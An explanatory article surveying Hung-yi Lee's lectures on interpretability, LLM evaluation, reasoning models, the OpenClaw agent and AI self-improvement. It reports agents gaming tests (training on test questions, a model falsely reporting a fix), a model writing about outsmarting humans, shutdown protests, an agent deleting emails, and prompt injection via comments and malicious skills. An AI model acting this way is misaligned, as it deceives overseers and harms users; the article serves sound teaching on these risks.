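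A model trained on stories about robots that protest being shut down can continue those stories, so its own protest is weak evidence that it wants to survive. Lee also warns that a model's statements about itself are not guaranteed to be credible. But knowing that a protest comes from stories does not tell us what the model would do if it could act on it, because the model may also have learned from those stories what the robots do next.

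Lee distinguishes three complaints people make when they call AI a "black box". The first is that the developer keeps the model or its training data secret. The second is that nobody can follow the model's reasoning, as they could with a small decision tree. Lee concentrates on the third, that nobody can explain a particular answer. What counts as an explanation depends on the audience. When a model continues "Hung-yi Lee, which class?" with "Daikin", it may be enough for some people to know that there is an advertisement for Daikin air conditioners.

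Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model. In probing, they train a small classifier on these numbers to see whether it can recover a piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. One of Lee's examples is a "lie detector". Its training data includes the true statement that the Earth goes round the Sun and the false one that ice sinks in water, and it then judges new statements. The name is misleading because the detector picks up only whether a statement is true or false, and a lie also requires an intention to deceive.

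By March 2025, Lee was teaching a stricter standard of evidence at National Taiwan University. If a neuron, one of the small units in a network, becomes active whenever a model swears, that shows only a correlation. If researchers remove the neuron and the model can no longer swear, they have better evidence that the neuron contributes to the swearing. They can also check whether different levels of activity produce milder or stronger swearing.

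Lee explains that single neurons are still hard to interpret because several can share one function and each can have more than one. Using neurons in combination lets a model represent far more than it could if each neuron had its own function. One layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 neurons, which would allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations even if each could only be on or off. Researchers therefore look for directions, or vectors, that combine many neurons. Lee shows vectors for flattery and for telling the truth.

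To find many of them at once, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds each internal state h of the model from a shared dictionary of vectors v:

h = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + e

The α values show how much of each vector the state contains, and e is the part left over. Training makes the following total small across all the states:

L = Σ‖e‖² + λΣ|α|

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, but that is not enough, because the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) can rebuild any list of three numbers perfectly without revealing what the numbers mean. The second term pushes the program to use as few vectors as possible for each state, and λ sets how strongly. This is meant to make each vector stand for something a person can recognise.

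A simpler method, the logit lens, takes the numbers from a middle layer and converts them into tokens as if they came from the last one. In autumn 2025, Lee used it at National Taiwan University to examine how Llama 2 translates the French "fleur" into the Chinese 花, and described it as a glimpse of the model's "thinking process". Another method, Patchscopes, copies the internal state for a phrase into a new prompt and has the model describe it. When Lee tries this with his own name, the model calls him a teacher at National Taiwan University if he asks for a short introduction, and a chubby nerd if he asks for his secret. Lee notes in the March slides that the wording of the new prompt may influence what researchers think they have found inside the model.

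### Why general models are hard to grade

A general assistant is harder to test than a translation program, which needs only a translation test, because people ask it for all sorts of things and two very different answers to the same request can both be good. Lee showed in May 2024 at National Taiwan University that even multiple-choice testing is difficult. If the right option is B, a model may reply "the answer is b" or give the value printed beside B, and the grading program has to recognise both. Examiners can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. But if B is the most probable of the four and "3" is more probable still, it is unclear whether to count the answer as right. Some models also score differently when the correct option is always A.

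Older methods for scoring translations and summaries count how many words match a reference answer. Lee's example is the English word "humor", which a translator can render as 幽默 or 詼諧. If the reference uses one and the translator chooses the other, a program that compares the characters gives no credit for it.

People can judge the meaning of an answer, but they also respond to its style. On the website Chatbot Arena, they vote for the better of two answers. In May 2025, Lee showed students at National Taiwan University how the site adjusts its rankings for factors other than a model's ability. He also warned that models may have memorised test answers, and quoted Goodhart's law that once people make a measure a target, it stops being a good measure.

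### Language models as judges

Lee's own research tests language models as a cheaper alternative to human judges. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023), Cheng-Han Chiang, then a doctoral student at National Taiwan University, and Lee used 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, written from the same 200 prompts. Three certified English teachers rated every story from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the prompt, and four language models received the same instructions. The two weaker models did not clearly rate the human stories higher. The two stronger ones, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, did, as the teachers had.

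| Judge | Likability: human stories | Likability: GPT-2 stories | Relevance: human stories | Relevance: GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 3.78 | 2.59 | 3.35 | 2.38 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 4.40 | 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 2.44 | 1.59 | 3.29 | 2.02 |

Agreement about individual stories was much weaker. Chiang and Lee compared how the teachers and text-davinci-003 ranked them, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was around 0.4 for relevance but only 0.12 to 0.22 for the other qualities. The teachers often disagreed among themselves too, especially about likability. The experiment supports using a model to compare two large groups of texts, at least when one group is clearly worse, but gives much less support for trusting a model's mark on a single essay.

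Hiring a teacher to rate 200 stories cost $140, while using the best model available through OpenAI's paid service cost less than $5. But ChatGPT tended to give violent or rude stories low marks for likability, probably because of its safety training. Chiang and Lee also advised against using models to judge factual accuracy. They recommended using models for quick checks during development and people for feedback before release.

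In a follow-up, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT to rate summaries of news articles. For coherence, its scores had a correlation of 0.34 with human scores when it gave only a number, and 0.64 when it analysed the summary first. The correlation was 0.56 when it gave the number first and then explained it, which is surprising because the rating came before the explanation. Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model is asked to explain its rating, it gives one that is easier to justify. Asking for an explanation can therefore improve a rating even though the explanation isn't the reason for it, which fits Lee's warning about trusting models' descriptions of themselves.

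In 2024 Lee asked whether model judges favour certain kinds of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which includes models released up to April 2026, found little bias towards longer answers when judges compared two at a time. The order of the answers was a bigger problem. Two judges already in commercial use gave almost the same results when researchers repeated the test, yet both had a severe order bias, which researchers can detect only if they swap the answers. The study also found that simple agreement rates make judges look better than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Correcting for this lowered the agreement rates on one benchmark by 34 to 41 percentage points.

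The verdict also depends on which model is the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that a panel of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias. It also cites a finding that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, so a panel of the strongest models may agree on the same wrong answer.

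## What Lee says about agents, self-improvement and risk

### Reasoning models

In his May 2025 slides at National Taiwan University, Lee lists four ways to get a model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do. Developers can ask for the reasoning in the prompt, build a fixed workflow around the model, train it to imitate worked solutions, or use reinforcement learning that rewards results, for which his example is DeepSeek-R1.

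The reward depends only on the final answer, which a program compares with the known correct one, so no reward model has to predict people's judgements, as one does in RLHF. Lee returned to this method in April 2026 in National Taiwan University's *Self-Correction*, summing it up as "it doesn't matter what happens, as long as the answer is right". A model can therefore receive the full reward for faulty reasoning that happens to end in the correct number.

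These models are also not trained to limit the length of their reasoning, and Lee devotes a whole lecture to stopping them from overthinking. Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers, but this may be only because hard questions produce both. Lee cites *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), which controls for difficulty by comparing several answers to the same question. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and the correct answers were often shorter than the wrong ones.

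One remedy is to train a model on its shortest correct solutions. Another is to give it a target length and include that in the reward:

r = c − α|n* − n|

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n* is the target length in tokens, n is the actual length, and α sets the penalty. If α is 0.0003, a correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens over the target scores 0.7. Lee compares this with engineering, where the best engineer does the best job possible with limited resources rather than aiming for perfection.

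Lee supports his warning about memorised test answers in his May 2025 National Taiwan University slides on testing by citing *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). *GSM-Symbolic* changed the numbers in school maths problems and found that every model did worse. Another paper on the slides found that changing the order of the facts in a problem could cut accuracy by more than 30%. The models in both papers are now old, but the method is still useful because someone who understands a problem should be able to solve it with different numbers.

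Lee also covers ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computation was used.

### Checking an answer

Criticising is easier than writing, in Lee's view, so a model may be able to improve its own answer if a program automatically adds "check again". His April 2026 slides give a formula for whether this helps:

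new accuracy = A × K + (1 − A) × F

A is the accuracy before checking, K is the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and F is the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Suppose a model starts at 70%, keeps 90% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. Checking slightly lowers its accuracy, to 0.63 + 0.06, or 69%. The wording of the prompt also matters, because "Are you sure? Think again" encourages a model to change its answer, while "You should be right" encourages it to keep it.

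Checking also uses computation that could go towards answering the question several times and taking the most common answer. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), which Lee cites, found that this voting method was the better use of most practical computing budgets. Checking needed up to eight times as much computation to match it. Tie et al., in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that self-correction could improve accuracy, especially on complex tasks, but that reasoning models gained little from additional self-correction and took a long time.

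By April 2026, Lee was also presenting both sides of the argument about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. One paper on his slides gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Another paper counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and the trained models kept their advantage. Lee's position was more open than in November 2025, when he said that training after pretraining only adds finishing touches.

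### One task inside OpenClaw

Lee's first lecture of spring 2026 at National Taiwan University was about OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. According to his slides, it passes messages between a chat app such as WhatsApp and a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Lee calls OpenClaw the part of an AI agent that is not AI, because the agent's intelligence depends on the language model.

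Lee named his agent 小金 (Xiao Jin) and told it to start a YouTube channel. It drew a profile picture, wrote a description of itself and suggested a video about AI agents. Once he agreed, it researched the subject, wrote a script, made slides and generated a voice-over. Lee then approved the video and told the agent to upload it.

Suppose Lee asks for a video in which the agent introduces itself. The model has no information about the agent's identity or who is asking, so OpenClaw puts a long set of instructions before the request. These come from text files that describe the agent's name and goals, its owner, its memories and the tools it can use. They also list its "skills", written procedures for particular jobs. The resulting prompt can exceed 4,000 tokens, even for a single question.

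The list includes a skill for making videos, so the model generates a line of text requesting that file. The model is still only continuing the word chain, but OpenClaw treats the line as a command, opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which retains nothing between calls. The skill's first step is to write a script, so the model's next command saves one. The cycle continues through slides, voice-over and editing until the model writes an ordinary reply, which OpenClaw sends to Lee.

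Lee uses a voice-over example to show how an agent can make its own tools. The speech program garbles 我是小金 ("I am Xiao Jin"), so he tells the agent to check each recording with speech recognition and try again up to five times. The agent can write a short program that does this and accepts a recording when the recognised text scores at least 0.6 for similarity to the script.

To remember anything after the conversation ends, the agent has to write it to a file. The model decides what to save and when, and it searches these files later. Lee warns that a model may say it will remember something without editing any file, in which case it will forget. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces older parts with a summary.

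OpenClaw can also prompt the model at regular intervals to carry out standing instructions, which may be as vague as "move towards your goal". These regular prompts let the agent keep working when nobody is watching.

### Dangers and precautions

OpenClaw can run any text command, including one that deletes files. A stranger could try to trigger such a command through prompt injection, for example in a comment on the agent's YouTube channel. Lee's first defence is an instruction in the agent's memory to read comments but not obey them. This depends on the model following the instruction, so he also suggests a setting that makes OpenClaw check before it runs a command. Lee says this check makes no exceptions because it has no intelligence.

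OpenClaw uses the same kind of firm limit on sub-agents, which a model can start to handle part of a job. The program disables the tool that sub-agents would need to start further sub-agents, because they could otherwise keep passing the work on. Such limits are more reliable than instructions, but a check that relies on human approval can still fail if people get used to clicking "yes".

Skills are another risk because users can download them from strangers. Lee cites Koi Security, which found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or about 12%, were malicious. He also cites Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta whose agent deleted emails. He presents her case right after his slides on summarising old conversations, and a summary can lose an instruction such as "ask me first".

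Lee compares an agent to a student or an intern, who will make mistakes and needs somewhere safe to make them. He advises people to install it on a new or freshly wiped computer, keep their usual accounts and passwords from it, check what it has done, and teach it safety rules. These precautions limit the damage on the owner's computer, but an agent with its own email or YouTube account can still harm other people.

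### AI Agent = Harness + LLM

In his May 2026 slides at National Taiwan University, Lee writes "AI Agent = Harness + LLM" (large language model). A harness is literally the gear for controlling a horse. National Taiwan University's *Harness Engineering*, from April 2026, explains that a model's harness uses written rules to control how the model approaches a task, tools to control what it can do, and a set workflow to control how it behaves.

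Lee argues that a model's failure may come from poor guidance rather than a lack of ability. He demonstrates this by asking Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to fix a fault in a program. The model doesn't look for the file, but invents its own version of the program and reports that it has finished. Lee then adds instructions to list the files, read them before changing anything, and stop only when the task meets its success criteria. With these instructions, the same model finds and repairs the fault and passes the test. The result supports his point, though it is one example with one model.

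He also warns that scolding an agent too much may do harm. If a user calls a model an idiot, the model may continue the text with what an idiot would do. Lee supports this with Anthropic research that adjusted vectors for "desperate" and "calm" inside a model during a programming task. One output includes the question of whether the model is supposed to cheat. The research changed the model's internal state directly, so it is only indirect evidence about insults.

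### Can AI grow by itself?

Lee's two lectures on self-improvement in May 2026 open with the "technological singularity", the idea that AI could start improving itself faster than people can follow. In the slides for the first lecture at National Taiwan University, Lee credits the mathematician I. J. Good with describing a self-improving machine in 1965 as humanity's last invention, since it could design everything that came after it. He also quotes a 2026 forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Clark compares this to crossing the Rubicon, a point of no return.

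Lee points out that self-improvement has no clear definition. He treats it as a process in which people gradually give up control, and says that many systems described as self-improving still involve people, though less than before.

People can let a model produce its own training answers, for example by having it correct its first attempts and training it on the results. They can also let it help design the reward. A robot that earns a point only for opening a door may never learn to open it, so an AI can add half a point for touching the handle. People still judge the robot by whether the door opens.

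A model can even set its own loss. One method rewards certainty by reducing entropy, which is low when most of the probability is on one answer:

H = −Σ p ln p

If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, the entropy is about 0.76. At 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it falls to about 0.11. But the formula does not include the correct answer, so becoming certain of a wrong answer lowers the loss just as much.

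### The proposer, the solver and the verifier

The next step is to let AI write the questions too. A proposer writes a problem, a solver tries to answer it, and a verifier judges the answer. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer, and the proposer earns one for a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems, and in principle the loop can continue without people.

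*R-Zero* (2025), one of the systems Lee cites, starts with two copies of the same model. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the main part of the proposer's reward is:

1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is highest when half the attempts agree and zero when they all do. This training used no human-written questions or answers, and it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese base model, by 6.49 points on maths tests and 7.54 on general reasoning.

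One objection is that a model that grades itself can reinforce its own mistakes, and R-Zero's results partly support this. As the questions became harder, the share of answers chosen by majority vote that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The model still improved because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt, but when most attempts contain the same mistake, the model is rewarded for repeating it.

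*Absolute Zero* (2025) partly avoids this problem by running code to check answers, but this works only for tasks that code can check. Lee also shows what he calls its "Oh-no moment", when a model in training wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". One such passage is weak evidence of a real aim, as is a model's protest at being shut down.

Lee concludes, "External information is still needed." One of his examples is SPICE, in which the proposer writes questions from real documents that the solver cannot see. The documents give the verifier something to rely on other than the model's opinion.

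External tests do not solve everything, because models can cheat on them. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to train weaker models to do well on a set of tests. According to Lee's slides, some agents trained the models on the test questions or downloaded a model that someone else had trained. One left a comment in its code about repeating the data "to overfit", which means fitting the examples so closely that the model may fail on new ones.

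### Improving the harness

An agent can also improve without any change to its model. In the second May lecture, Lee covers systems that rewrite prompts, memory and workflows, then keep the versions that score best. One of them, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), kept a collection of coding agents that modified their own code. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Newer systems also let an agent change the procedure used to improve it.

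Lee judged that AI in May 2026 was "probably still only at the riverside". Evidence from later in the year is mixed. Decrypt reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Although AI wrote most of the lab's production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in November that a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

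The two statements are compatible if AI is helping with more of the work while people still direct it, which is close to Lee's idea of gradually letting go. Asking which decisions people still make is therefore more useful than asking whether AI has crossed the river.

### Growth out of control

Lee ends the second lecture by asking whether growth could get out of control. This is the closest he comes to the broad meaning of alignment. In AI-assisted notes on the lecture, *AI 要跨越卢比孔河了吗？*, cnfjlhj (2026) distinguishes between what people really want, the description they give the AI, and the goal the AI works out from that description. Any difference between them can grow as the system keeps improving itself.

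Lee uses the peacock as an example. A long tail may once have been a sign of a healthy mate whose young were likely to survive. If peahens keep choosing longer tails, the tail eventually makes survival harder, although it still attracts mates. He also uses the film *I, Robot*, in which people want robots to protect human welfare and reduce this goal to a few laws. The central computer, VIKI, decides that obeying the laws means taking away people's freedom.

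According to cnfjlhj, Lee's answer is that people should keep monitoring how the system develops. This is sensible, but it is difficult because the systems in the lecture need less and less human involvement. His examples show how a goal can go wrong, but not how likely this is in a real AI system. Lee's slides on agents and self-improvement contain nothing about human extinction or regulation.

### Hype, work and responsibility

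Lee enjoys the strange things agents do, but he also examines what is behind them. He discussed Moltbook, a social network for agents, in National Taiwan University's *AI Agent 的核心技術* ("Core technology of AI agents") in March 2026. Posts there set out a religion based on shellfish, with tenets such as "the heartbeat is prayer". Lee then cited research that found agents on the site usually replied once and hardly ever had a real conversation. The agents that talked most about self-awareness interacted with the fewest others.

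The same lecture describes AI's role at work changing from a tool that carries out one command at a time, to a collaborator that completes a task with a person, to an agent that completes it alone. Lee uses academic research as his example. Agents can already write papers, and the 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI research association, officially used AI to comment on submissions but not to score them. At a conference for papers written by AI, fewer than 20% of submissions were accepted, and several people involved complained that the models lacked creativity.

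Lee concludes that in the early days of AI agents, what people want to do matters more than what they can do. In May he explained that agents can plan experiments and even find research questions, but people usually still choose the field. This advantage may not last, because researchers are trying to give AI motives of its own, such as curiosity. Lee also advises people to check what an agent has done, which takes some skill. Someone who can't read code may know exactly what program they want and still miss a dangerous fault in it.

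By October 2026 Lee was more enthusiastic. He told the magazine Business Today (今周刊) that "the era of everyone having an agent is coming" and imagined each person having several, according to Newtalk's *出一張嘴就完工、還會自訂KPI…揭密AI代理人最強實用現場* (2026), a reprint of the magazine's article. He said people used to tell computers how to do something, but can now give an agent a goal and let it plan the work. The agent can also set its own performance targets and check whether it has met them.

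Those targets need care because an agent can meet a target it has set for itself without doing what its owner wanted. The article ends with a warning from unnamed experts, not Lee, that AI can never take responsibility and that people must make the final decision. The warning fits Lee's advice in March to treat an agent like an intern and check its work.
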